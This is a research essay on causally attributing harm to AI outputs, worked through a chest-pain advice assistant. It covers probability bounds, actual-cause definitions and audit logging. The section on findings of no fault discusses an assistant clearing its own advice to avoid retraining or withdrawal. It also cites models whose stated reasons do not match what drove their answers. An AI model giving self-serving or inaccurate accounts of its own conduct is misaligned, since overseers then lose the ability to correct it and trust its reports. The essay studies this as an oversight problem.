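The theorem also applies to doctors, statisticians and courts, so it can't justify rejecting the system's model while keeping theirs. Everyone needs assumptions that the data do not supply, but some assumptions are easier to challenge than others. Mackenzie asks Pearl how anyone can tell that a causal model is right, and Pearl answers that nobody ever knows for sure and that we can only prove models wrong. Mackenzie then reminds him that he once answered the same question "By argument". People can argue with a statistician's graph because its arrows are on paper, whereas the assumptions inside a trained network would have to be extracted before anyone could argue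 with them.

### What the system's behaviour leaves open

Inferring a system's beliefs from its behaviour is harder than it may seem. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about those beliefs from the system's decisions and their results. They assume that the system acts as if it had a structural causal model and chose whatever that model predicts will score best. They define a belief as any probability that follows from the model. This does not commit them to a view about what goes on inside the system.

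They also assume that the system is grounded. In their notation, P is the true distribution and P̂ the one in the system's model. The system is grounded in an environment if

P̂(v | do(d)) = P(v | do(d))

for every decision d, where v stands for the values of all the observed variables. In words, the system's predictions about the effects of each of its decisions match the real effects in that environment. Bellot and colleagues consider this reasonable for a system that developers trained there by reinforcement learning. It is a generous assumption for a chat assistant, which makes the negative results more striking.

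Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, d = 0 and d = 1. Blood pressure Z is 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if the patient does well. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can see which type a patient is. The system is grounded, so it knows exactly how often each treatment works. The hospital now wants to use it for people who also take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen:

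| Patient type | Usual Z | Does well in training (both models) | Does well with Z fixed at 1 (first model) | Does well with Z fixed at 1 (second model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | under d = 1 only | under d = 1 only | under d = 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | under d = 1 only | under neither | under d = 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | under d = 0 only | under d = 1 only | under d = 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | under both | under both | under both |
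| 5 | 0 | under neither | under d = 1 only | under d = 0 only |

In training, 40% of patients do well under d = 0 and 60% under d = 1, whichever model the system has. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose Z was already 1, but the models differ on the other three types. Under the first model, 20% of patients who take the drug do well under d = 0 and 80% under d = 1, compared with 80% and 40% under the second model. A system with the first model would therefore choose d = 1 for these patients and a system with the second would choose d = 0, although the two systems behave identically until then.

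The advantage of d = 1 for these patients ranges from −40 to +80 percentage points across all the models that fit the observations. The range widens if the system is only roughly grounded and narrows if the observer has also watched it in other environments. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, past behaviour rules out nothing.

Attribution depends more on what the system believes about harm. Bellot and colleagues use the counterfactual comparative account, on which a decision harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. For a decision d, a baseline decision d₀ and a context c, they define the harm gap as

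Ω(d, d₀, c) = E_P̂[ max{0, Y_d₀ − Y_d} | c ].

Y_d is the outcome under decision d. When Y can only be 0 or 1, Ω is the probability, according to the system's own model, that a person in context c does well under the baseline and badly under d. Behaviour and its results narrow this belief to a range:

max{0, E[Y_d₀ | c] − E[Y_d | c]} ≤ Ω ≤ min{E[Y_d₀ | c], 1 − E[Y_d | c]}.

The formula above follows from the definition of Ω. The one printed in the paper appears to be a mistake, because it bounds the probability of doing well under both decisions. For mild chest pain, 98% of users stay safe after "rest" and 99% after "go". The printed formula would put the harm gap of "rest" at 97% to 98%, although only 2% of these users come to harm after "rest". The formula above gives 1% to 2%.

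For severe cases, 50% of people stay safe after "rest" and 80% after "go", so "rest" harms between 30% and 50%. Two grounded assistants could have models at opposite ends of this range. In one model, the 20% who come to harm after "go" would also have come to harm at home, so "rest" harms only 30%. In the other, hospital harms and home harms strike different people, so "rest" harms 50% and "go" harms another 20%. Both assistants predict the right rates and recommend "go". If a patient rested and came to harm, the first assistant would tell the family that the illness may have been to blame, while the second would tell them that the advice certainly was.

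Bellot and colleagues write in their introduction that behaviour alone provably cannot reveal a system's perception of harm or fairness. This is too strong for harm, since a range of 30% to 50% is useful and excludes zero. It is accurate for their measure of fairness, which concerns whether the system believes that a person would have fared the same as a member of another group. That range is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero, so no behaviour could show that a system intended to be unfair. In the example with two treatments, the harm from choosing d = 1 over d = 0 is 20% under both models, because only type 3 does well under d = 0 but not under d = 1. The observations alone are consistent with anything from 0 to 40%.

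The same paper, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, contains a reply to this argument. The limits it establishes apply to an observer who has only behaviour to go on, so Bellot and colleagues conclude that developers should design world models deliberately and that researchers should learn to infer the ones that systems already have. Their conference poster for the paper also lists encouraging causal modelling for AI safety among its main outcomes, and they cite some of the guardrail proposals that proponents of the third view rely on. They also note that they do not use what systems say. An investigator could ask the assistant what it believes, though Bellot and colleagues doubt that what a system says will always match what it does.

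Better access would show what the system believes, which matters if the dispute is about whether it gave advice that its own model rated as dangerous. But it would not show that the belief is true. The assistants at both ends of the range are perfectly grounded, so no training outcome could have corrected either of them. The causal hierarchy applies again here, one level up, because the rates of harm under each kind of advice do not determine how many people the advice harmed.

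### The mistake that clears itself

So far the assistant has had the right rates of harm. Suppose instead it has wrongly learned that 20% of severe cases come to harm under either advice, when the true rates are 50% for "rest" and 20% for "go". Since the two seem equally safe, the assistant chooses "rest" as the kinder answer, which spares the user a frightening night in a waiting room. The user comes to harm. Asked whether its advice was to blame, the assistant compares 20% with 20% and concludes that the advice made no difference.

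The same false belief led the assistant to give the bad advice and then to clear it. A verdict is evidence only if different facts would have changed it, and this assistant would have cleared "rest" whether or not the advice was dangerous.

Self-review is fairly good at catching slips but useless against settled errors. The assistant in the replay example made a slip. It correctly treated "rest" as dangerous in severe cases but graded this message as mild, which it does one time in five. If asked to grade the message again, it would answer "severe" four times in five, which would reveal the slip. A settled error comes from a false belief, which the assistant will repeat every time it is asked. Settled errors are also more dangerous, because they affect every user in the same situation.

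One reply is that the harm itself is new information. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident that severe users who rest come to harm 20% of the time, and gives a 5% chance to the true rate, which is 50%. One harmed user lowers its confidence in the false rate only to 88%. If ten out of twenty such users came to harm, its confidence would fall to 18%, so a modest number of outcomes could correct its mistake. But the assistant seldom learns how its users fared, so somebody else has to supply the outcomes.

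Even then, the system can fit the new figures without correcting the mistake. It may raise its estimate of harm in severe cases to 50% under either advice, which still implies that the advice makes no difference. Refuting that requires outcomes for comparable users who got the other advice, so all the first view's conditions about confounders and positivity apply again.

Learning of the harm can also change the assistant's estimate of how ill the user was. Suppose the message gave no clue to the severity, and the assistant has the correct rate of harm for mild cases, 2%. When it learns of the harm, its estimated probability that the case was severe rises from 20% to 71%. It will conclude that the user was probably gravely ill, in which case its model implies that no advice could have helped.

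A developer could instead use a separately trained model as the judge. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose one model in ten wrongly predicts that severe cases fare equally under either advice. If the errors are independent, a second model will be right in nine of ten cases where the first is wrong. If the error usually comes from the same outdated articles, the second model might be right in only two of those ten. Its overall accuracy is 90% either way, so a developer who wants to rely on it should measure how often it is right when the first is wrong. That requires cases where trials have established the answer, so the value of the second model's verdict still depends on outside evidence.

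### When a finding of no fault pays

A system may also benefit from the verdict. If the developer would retrain or withdraw the assistant after a finding against it, a finding of no fault prevents that. It also spares the developer a payment to the family. This matters even if the assistant wants nothing, because if a developer rewards incident reports that close cases quickly, training will favour reports that find nothing wrong.

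*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) bases its design on this concern. It is a plan for recording what groups of AI agents do, so that outsiders can investigate if the agents cause harm. It starts from the premise that, in current practice, the agents under investigation write the record themselves. It therefore puts recorders that the agents do not control at five points: where an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends another agent a message, writes to memory, or hands over a task. Each recorder numbers its entries so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap.

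Software turns the entries into a causal graph, which records an agent's explanation of its own behaviour as text that somebody wrote, with no causal arrows attached. Suppose the chest-pain assistant explains the next morning that it advised rest because the user had mentioned lifting a heavy box. The graph would show that the assistant produced this sentence and when, but it would not include an arrow from the box to the advice. That arrow would be added only if an investigator removed the mention of the box from the message, reran the assistant many times, and found that the advice changed. Sardianos and colleagues justify this rule with experiments in which models' stated reasons did not match what drove their answers.

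They also grade every finding by the evidence behind it:

| Tier | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story based on correlations in the record | A hypothesis to test |
| E1 | A sealed record from one recorder, with proof that nobody altered it or left anything out | A description of what the record contains, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | E1 plus counterfactual tests, with their margin of error and the extent of the search | A claim about what caused the harm |
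| E3 | E2 plus independent recorders in other organisations | A claim that names the person or organisation responsible |

The developer's preparations before the incident set the highest tier that an investigation can reach. Without sealed recording, every finding stays at E0, however careful the investigators are afterward. Investigators who find no cause must report how far they looked, and Sardianos and colleagues do not allow anyone to present such a result as an exoneration. That rule addresses the worry about convenient findings of no fault.

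The scheme is stricter than it needs to be in the chest-pain case. Its counterfactual tests are reruns, which stop at the assistant's reply. An investigator could use them to reach E2 for the claim that a note about panic attacks caused the advice, but not for the claim that the advice caused the harm. The table also has no clear place for a careful comparison of logged outcomes between users who got different replies by chance, although such a comparison can support a causal claim about users in general.

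HANSARD is also only a design so far. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether recording at all five points is practical in a busy system. If a provider changes a closed model without notice, they would withhold E2, because reruns might no longer represent the model that acted.

The usual answer to arguments from interest is to give testimony less weight instead of excluding it. Courts hear defendants, who have an interest in the result, and let the other side question them. A statement against the speaker's own interest can be especially informative, so an investigator should not ignore the assistant if it volunteers that it misread the message. The developer has at least as much at stake as the assistant and controls the logs and the reruns, so the same argument is a reason not to rely on the developer's evidence alone. E3 is meant to address this by requiring recorders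 in more than one organisation.

HANSARD can accommodate most of this, because E0 lets an investigator use any account as a source of hypotheses. If the assistant reports that it relied on the note about panic attacks, the developer can delete the note and rerun the same message. If "rest" then becomes rare, the reruns show that the note influenced the output, and they would show this even if the assistant had denied it.

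## From an average effect to one particular harm

Suppose everyone accepts that 50% of users with severe chest pain come to harm after "rest" and 20% after "go". The family is asking whether this user would have been safe after the other advice, and the two rates only narrow the answer to a range of probabilities. Supporters of the first and third views may still feel that the rates settle the matter, since "rest" is clearly the worse advice.

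The family needs the probability of necessity (PN), the counterfactual probability defined earlier, P(H(go) = 0 | A = rest, H = 1).

The probability of sufficiency, PS, concerns a user who was told to go and stayed safe. It is the probability that "rest" would have harmed them:

PS = P(H(rest) = 1 | A = go, H = 0).

PN helps assign blame for a harm, while PS measures how dangerous an output would be to people who have so far escaped harm.

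### Why two rates give a range

Let x be the share of severely ill users who are harmed after "rest" but would be safe after "go". Since 50% are harmed after "rest", the share harmed under either advice is 0.5 − x. Since 20% are harmed after "go", the share harmed only by "go" is 0.2 − (0.5 − x), or x − 0.3. The remaining 0.8 − x are safe under both. No share can be negative, so x lies between 0.3 and 0.5. PN is x/0.5, so it lies between 0.6 and 1. PS is x/0.8, so it lies between 0.375 and 0.625.

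Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If r is the rate of harm after each piece of advice and there is no confounding,

max(0, 1 − r_go/r_rest) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − r_go)/r_rest).

They also show that these bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions or data. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) derives the same range of 0.6 to 1 from an imaginary trial in which 30% of headaches clear up with aspirin and 12% without. If Ann took aspirin and recovered, the probability that the aspirin cured her could be anywhere in that range, even if the trial was very large.

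Each end of the range corresponds to a possible population of severely ill users:

| | Overlapping harms | Separate harms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed under either advice | 20% | 0% |
| Harmed only by "rest" | 30% | 50% |
| Harmed only by "go" | 0% | 20% |
| Safe under either advice | 50% | 30% |
| Probability of necessity | 0.6 | 1 |

Bellot and colleagues' range for the harm gap ran between the same two extremes, but it concerned what an assistant believes, whereas the question here is what is true of the users. A trial with a million users would find rates of 50% and 20% in both populations, because each user gets only one piece of advice.

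The upper end of the range falls below 1 only when the two rates of harm add up to more than 100%. Most harms from an assistant's advice will be far too rare for that, so the rates can show that the advice probably caused the harm but almost never that it probably didn't. For example, if 2% of users came to harm after each kind of advice, PN could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

### Assuming that the output never prevents harm

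Monotonicity is the assumption that an output never prevents the harm in question. For the assistant, it means that nobody would be safe after "rest" but come to harm after "go". Only the population with overlapping harms fits this assumption, and its PN is exactly 0.6.

This assumption favors the developer because it gives the lowest value of PN, even though it denies that "rest" ever protects anyone. If hospitals harm some people who would have been safe at home, then fewer of the people harmed after "go" would have been harmed either way, so more of the users who rested and came to harm could have been saved by going.

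If v is the share of severe users harmed only by "go", the corrected PN is 0.6 + 2v. Suppose doctors review the 320 harms that followed "go" in severe cases and find that 80 of them, such as infections caught on the ward, happened to people who would have been safe at home. Then v is 80 in 1,600, or 5%, and PN is 0.7. The doctors' findings are also judgements about what would have happened otherwise, but some of these are fairly easy to make.

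Monotonicity is more plausible for some outputs and recipients than for others. It is a reasonable approximation for heart attacks, where treatment saves far more people than it harms. It is much less plausible for mild chest pain, because a healthy person who goes to hospital risks an infection, an unnecessary procedure or an accident on the way. It is more plausible for some outputs of AI agents than for advice. For instance, a mistaken command to delete a customer's backup is very unlikely to prevent a loss of data.

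Random assignment doesn't guarantee monotonicity. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, point out that it can fail if a treatment helps most people but works less well than the alternative in some subgroups. Tian and Pearl offer a partial check. If monotonicity holds, the rate of harm in ordinary use must lie between the rates if everyone got "go" and if everyone got "rest". The logged rate for severe cases is 26%, which lies between 20% and 50%. But both populations in the table would pass this check, so passing it is very weak evidence of monotonicity.

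### Combining an experiment with ordinary records

Tian and Pearl also show that combining an experiment with ordinary records can reveal more than either does alone. In their hypothetical lawsuit, a man died after choosing to take a drug. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 people assigned the drug died, compared with 14 in 1,000 of those not assigned it. The trial alone gives a lower bound on PN of only 0.125. Among people who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users died, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users.

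Half of the people in those records took the drug, so the non-users who died make up 14 in 1,000 of everyone in the records. The trial shows that 14 in 1,000 would die if nobody took the drug. The non-users already account for all of those deaths, so every user who died would have lived without the drug, and PN is 1.

The same counting works for the chest-pain assistant even if nobody graded the severity of the cases. In the logs, 672 of 10,000 users came to harm, 344 of them after "rest". Suppose the developer has the assistant tell everyone to go to hospital for a trial period, and 4.8% of users come to harm, or 480 in 10,000. At least 192 of the 672 harms would then not have happened if everyone had been told to go, and those 192 must all be among the 344 that followed "rest". PN is therefore at least 192/344, or about 0.56. Dawid, Musio and Murtas note that the calculation needs no experimental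 data on people assigned the suspected cause. The developer therefore doesn't need a trial that tells everyone with chest pain to rest, which would be far harder to defend than one that sends them all to hospital.

In the lawsuit, the records narrow the range because people chose the drug for reasons connected with their illness. An assistant's choice of advice is effectively random once an analyst has adjusted for everything in its context, so adding the logs to a trial doesn't narrow the range any further.

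### Knowing more about the user

Suppose doctors can divide the severe cases into two equal groups. Patients in the first group have a blocked artery that a hospital can usually open, and 80% come to harm after "rest" but only 10% after "go". Patients in the second group have an illness that the usual treatment tends to make worse, and 20% come to harm after "rest" and 30% after "go". The averages are still 50% and 20%, but the lower bound on PN rises from 0.6 to 0.7 for severe cases, and is 0.875 for a user known to have the blocked artery. The figures also rule out monotonicity, since "go" harms some people in the second group who would have been safe at home.

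Zhang and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are sharp too. In one of their examples, an exposure cuts the overall rate of harm from 45% to 25%. It lowers the rate from 80% to 10% in half the population but raises it from 10% to 40% in the other half. At least 60% of the people harmed after the exposure would not have been harmed without it. An update that makes an assistant safer on average could likewise cause most of the harms that follow it.

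More information can also move one person outside the range that applied to the group. Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021), in *Causes of Effects*, imagine a vaccine trial showing that the vaccine saves between 10% and 50% of people. Knowing how survival varies with ancestry narrows this range to between 27.5% and 50%. Yet the probability that the vaccine saves a particular person is between 55% and 75% for someone of one ancestry and at most 25% for someone of the other. Similarly, the range of 0.6 to 1 for the chest-pain user applies only if all we know is that the case was severe, the advice was "rest" and harm followed.

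Dividing users into finer groups makes the estimates less precise. Even with the full severe group of 400 users told to rest and 1,600 told to go, the 95% confidence interval for the lower bound of 0.6 runs from about 0.54 to 0.65. Zhang and colleagues' method for calculating such intervals works in randomised trials if the treatment's effect isn't close to zero in too many of the groups. When it is, they suggest using coarser groups, though that may widen the bounds.

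### Knowing the mechanism

Investigators often trace each step between a cause and its effect, hoping to make the cause obvious. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) finds that this can help surprisingly little. In its example, a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds, so the probability that it caused a treated child's good health is between 0.5 and 1. If the medicine works through a long chain of similar steps, and the investigator observes a positive result at every one, the range may shrink only to between 0.58 and 1.

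Evidence about a single step can be more informative if that step is decisive. Suppose children can get the medicine only by prescription, and it cures anyone who would otherwise be ill. If we know that Ann took it, the probability that the prescription made her well is exactly two thirds. Further evidence about the steps in between cannot raise that probability.

Tracing the steps is more useful for ruling out a suspected cause, because one missing step is enough. If the user ignored the assistant and went straight to hospital, and would have done the same had it said "go", the advice didn't cause the harm. Mueller and colleagues show how a mechanism can lower the upper limit even for people whose intermediate steps nobody has observed. In their example, the recovery rate is 50% with or without a drug, so the drug could be responsible for recovery in up to 50% of patients. If the drug can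 affect recovery only through inflammation, and the inflammation rate is 10% either way, the limit falls to 10%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how investigators who know only parts of the mechanism can use those parts as constraints.

### Dividing responsibility between two risk factors

A harm can have several necessary causes, so their probabilities of necessity can add up to more than 100%. In one study, the lung cancer rate was 0.12% among people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. For a worker with both exposures who develops lung cancer, the probability of necessity under monotonicity is 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos.

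A court that has to divide damages needs shares that add up to 100%. Luo, Deng and colleagues (June 2026) proposed a way to calculate them in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*. They sort patients by which exposures would have given them cancer: only both together, either one, smoking alone, asbestos alone, or neither because the cancer would have come anyway. Their basic rule assigns all the responsibility to an exposure that acts alone, half to each if both are active, and none to either if the cancer would have come anyway. Nobody can tell which type a particular worker is, so the method averages over the types. Smoking's share is 51.77%, asbestos's is 45.57%, and the remaining 2.66% goes to the worker's background risk.

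The incidence rates do not determine how common each type is, but under this rule the unknown part cancels out. Under a rule that treats an employer's negligence more severely, it does not cancel, and asbestos's share is between 56.19% and 57.41%. Changing the rule moves the share by more than ten percentage points, while not knowing how common each type is leaves it uncertain by just over one. Most of the disagreement would therefore be about what is fair, and Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to experts in the relevant field.

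The method assumes a rule fixed in advance, monotonicity, no confounding, and two factors that do not affect each other. The last assumption excludes many of the ways people might want to divide responsibility for an AI system. The severity of an illness affects the advice, and an assistant's first reply affects its second, so the method can't divide responsibility between the two factors in either pair.

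*Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) considers two causes in sequence, where the first can influence the second. If last night's advice led the assistant to repeat itself in the morning, the first reply started the process and the second completed it. Weitze argues that the joint part of the effect could reasonably be credited to either, even if we knew every counterfactual. He would report the smallest and largest share that each cause could reasonably receive. The Shapley values that Shah uses for replay give one point in that range. Weitze also advises people making a decision to work out the best option directly, without dividing up credit first. That advice applies to a developer choosing how to fix the assistant, but not to a court that has to divide damages.

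### Harms that come in degrees

So far we have treated harm as something that either happens or doesn't, but heart damage varies in extent. In *Causal Attribution Analysis for Continuous Outcomes* (ICML 2025), Luo, Yu and colleagues estimate how much of such a harm a cause produced. Their main assumption is that people keep their rank, so whoever would do worst after one piece of advice would also do worst after the other.

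Suppose a user told to rest loses 40% of their heart function, a greater loss than 90% of similar users had after the same advice. At the same rank among similar users told to go, the loss is 25%. If this user would have had the same rank under either advice, being told to rest increased their loss by 15 percentage points. With no confounding, this assumption of constant rank identifies the effect on every individual. To separate the effects of several causes that influence one another, the method also assumes that no cause ever prevents a later one.

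Constant rank is a strong assumption. In the chest-pain example, it means that the 20% who come to harm after "go" are all among the 50% who come to harm after "rest". That is the population with overlapping harms, and it gives a PN of 0.6. The method gets a single answer because it assumes this overlap instead of establishing whether hospitals and home rest harm the same people.

### How far each view can go

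On the first view, an investigator with complete logs and a correct graph can say that, in a severe case, the probability that the advice caused the harm is at least 0.6. Whether that is enough to hold anyone liable depends on the legal standard of proof.

On the third view, even a system with a perfect model of the effects of its outputs faces the same limit. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) explains that models can agree on every intervention and still give different probabilities of necessity. If the assistant put the probability at 0.8, that figure would depend on an assumption about how much the two kinds of harm overlap. By the formula above, v would have to be 10%, so half of the harms after "go" would have happened to people who were safe at home. An investigator should ask for that assumption and have doctors check it.

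The fourth view does fairly well here, because the evidence that narrows the range most is about this user's body and comes from outside the system. An autopsy might show damage that no hospital could have repaired, or a blockage that hospitals nearly always clear. Evidence about groups is no more useful when it comes from outside, so a regulator's trial would leave the same range as the developer's logs.

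Replay, which the second view relies on, can give a much narrower range for what happened inside the assistant. In the replay example, the assistant advised rest 90% of the time after grading a case mild and 2.5% of the time after grading it severe. The probability that the wrong grade was necessary for the advice is therefore between 0.97 and 1. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that, if a model always answers correctly when its reasoning is intact, rerunning it with one step replaced gives an exact probability without assuming monotonicity. Similarly, if the assistant always advised rest after the grade "mild", the probability would be exactly 0.975.

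If the system still produced the same words after the change when rerun with the saved random numbers, that would remove the remaining doubt. Nobody can hold the user's illness fixed in that way, although Tian and Pearl think it reasonable to treat a patient's physical characteristics as constant over a short period.

Dawid, Humphreys and Musio prove that, in a simple chain of causes, the first affects the last only if every link holds. If the links are independent, the investigator can multiply their probabilities, which puts the probability that the wrong grade caused the harm between 0.58 and 1. Almost all of that uncertainty is about whether the advice caused the harm, and rerunning the assistant more times cannot reduce it.

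## Harms with several causes, and what counts as harm

The probability of necessity quantifies the courts' but-for test. That test works badly when more than one thing could have caused the harm, because it can then rule out every contributor as a cause.

Suppose the severely ill user can't drive and refuses to call an ambulance. The assistant tells the user to rest, and when the user's daughter messages, it tells her there is no need to come. If it had only told the user to go to hospital instead, the user would have had no way to get there. If it had only told the daughter to come, she would have found a parent who insisted on resting. Either output was enough for the harm, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though the assistant could have prevented the harm by changing both.

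Another cause can also produce the harm before the output does. Suppose a user is having a heart attack that will kill them by morning if they stay at home, and the assistant tells them to rest. A pharmacy has also given them the wrong tablets, which kill them at midnight, and no hospital could have reversed the poisoning. Taking away just the tablets or just the advice would not have prevented their death by morning. Most people would still say that the tablets killed them and the advice did not, because they died before the advice could do any damage.

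The but-for test identifies too many causes when the harm follows a missing warning. Suppose the assistant never told the user to call an ambulance if the pain spread to their arm, and the user would have called and survived if warned. The assistant's silence is then a but-for cause of the harm, but so is the inaction of a neighbor who could have phoned, or of anyone else who might have given the warning.

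### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The idea is to apply the but-for test while holding some other facts as they actually were. Let M be the structural equations, u the values of the unobserved factors in this case, and φ the harm. X stands for one or more variables, and x for the values they had. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

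- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The suspected cause and the harm both happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If we change X and freeze W at its actual values, the harm does not happen.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The sign ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in this model and this case, and the square brackets contain what we set by intervention. When W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

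In the case of the daughter, if we change only the advice to the user, the message to the daughter remains and the harm still happens, whatever else we freeze. The same is true if we change only the message. Changing both prevents the harm, so the pair of outputs is the cause, and Halpern calls each output "part of a cause".

To model the tablets, we add two variables. Let K be 1 if the tablets kill the user and N be 1 if the untreated heart attack does. The user can die only once, so N can be 1 only if the advice was "rest" and K is 0. In fact K was 1 and N was 0. If we replace the tablets with the right ones and freeze N at 0, the user lives, so the tablets are a cause. If we instead change the advice to "go", the tablets still kill the user whichever facts we freeze, so the advice is neither a cause nor part of one.

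This result depends on K and N. A cruder model would include only the rule that the user dies if they take the wrong tablets or get the advice "rest". Its equation has the same form as the one for the daughter, so the advice would count as part of the cause. An investigator who leaves out how the user died can therefore blame an output that did not contribute to the death.

In the case of the missing warning, the user lives if we change the variable "warned" from 0 to 1, and W can stay empty. The assistant's silence is therefore a cause, but so is the neighbor's if the model has a variable for it. The definition allows omissions as causes but doesn't specify which ones matter, so an investigator needs a further standard, such as who had a duty to warn.

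Halpern's earlier definitions also let investigators set other variables to values they didn't actually have. We could then imagine that the daughter was on her way and find that the advice to rest was a cause by itself. So the definitions needed an extra condition to exclude overtaken causes, and critics kept finding counterexamples. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition, including the 2015 version, is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

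*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) discusses two assassins whose bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death, yet each is clearly responsible for it. Beckers prefers a definition based on the legal idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each shot was sufficient, so each is a cause on its own, not just part of one. This difference matters little to the family when both outputs came from one assistant. It could matter more if the daughter had used another company's assistant and each company argued that its own output had caused nothing by itself.

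Beckers also argues that causing an outcome is not enough for moral responsibility. For example, a hotel guest who turns on a light may cause a short circuit but could not have known that this would happen. He therefore also requires the agent to believe that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Applying this condition to the chest-pain case would require evidence of what the assistant represented about the danger of resting, which is hard to get.

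### Degrees of responsibility

If one of two sufficient outputs is part of a cause, so is one of two hundred, and it seems wrong to treat them alike. Chockler and Halpern addressed this in *Responsibility and blame* (2004). Let k be the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the harm depended on this one. The degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k).

A but-for cause has k = 0 and a degree of 1. The advice to rest has k = 1 and a degree of 1/2, because we would first have to change the message to the daughter. If 200 outputs were each sufficient for the harm, each would have a degree of 1/200. Like probabilities of necessity, these degrees are not shares of blame and need not add up to 1.

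Researchers disagree about whether the formula still applies under the 2015 definition. Sardianos and colleagues, who use that definition in HANSARD, say it does not, because k counts variables set to values they did not have and the 2015 definition never sets any. They report the number of frozen variables instead, and do not call it a degree of responsibility. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use the same definition but keep a degree of responsibility, which they calculate as

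ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| is the number of variables in the smallest cause and |W| the number frozen. They say this recovers the original degree.

It does for the daughter. The cause has two variables and none are frozen, so ρ is one half, as before. For the tablets, the two counts differ. Taken literally, the new formula gives them one half, because we had to freeze N. The original count gives them 1, because holding N at its actual value changes nothing. One half seems far too low for the only thing that killed the user. So Sardianos and colleagues are right that the old formula does not carry over unchanged. Anyone who reports a degree should state what they counted.

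Calculating any of this can take a long time, because the number of sets to try as W doubles with each added variable. Sardianos and colleagues cite proofs that checking even a single-variable cause is NP-complete under the 2015 definition, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking causes under the original definition is harder still.

Finding every cause takes even more work than checking one. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) describe their method as the first guaranteed to list every actual cause and nothing else. It starts from the absence of the harm and works backward through the equations to find every combination of values that would have produced that absence. The worst-case computation still grows exponentially, but the method was practical on random yes-or-no models with up to 15 variables. That is enough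 for a family's dispute over a few outputs, but not for a log with thousands of steps. The method also needs the equations as input.

### Comparing the outcome with a default action

In the cases above, harm meant that the user had a heart attack or died, and the only question was what caused it. Some researchers define harm itself in causal terms. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the same counterfactual comparative account of harm as Bellot and colleagues. They compare the outcome with the one that a default action would have brought. When an outcome can take only separate values, the harm is

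h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

Here a is the action taken, x the context, y the actual outcome and ā the default action. Y_ā is the outcome the default would have produced, and U measures how well off the user is. The formula averages how much better off the user would have been under the default, counting cases where the default would have been worse as zero. If U is 1 for a safe user and 0 for a harmed one, and "go" is the default, then for a user who was harmed, the harm done by "rest" equals the probability of necessity.

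The definition distinguishes between treatments that look identical in a trial. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but Treatment 1 kills no one. If the patients whom Treatment 2 kills are otherwise typical, half of them would have recovered untreated. The expected harm, compared with no treatment, is therefore 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

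These figures depend on the example's assumptions about how each treatment works. Based on the recovery rates alone, the expected harm of either treatment could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, for the same reason that two rates of harm gave only a range for the probability of necessity.

Richens and colleagues also propose subtracting the expected harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the score a system tries to maximize. They tested this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to randomized trial data, with a dose of zero as the default. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. With a weight of 100 on harm, the recommended dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Harm here means worse symptoms than the same patient would have had without the drug, so the 90% depends on how the model relates a patient's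 outcomes with and without the drug, which no trial can observe together.

They also prove that a developer can't always avoid needless harm by penalizing bad outcomes more heavily. Under mild conditions, for any score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, the world could change so that maximizing the score permits an action that harms people more than another action that serves them at least as well on average. Retraining the system on the same score would not fix this. The proof doesn't show that such changes are likely, only that they are possible.

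### Requiring an actual cause and a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility d, meaning how well off the person could expect to be. An event X = x harms someone who ends up with outcome o if two conditions hold:

- **H1:** u(o) < d. The person is worse off than the default.
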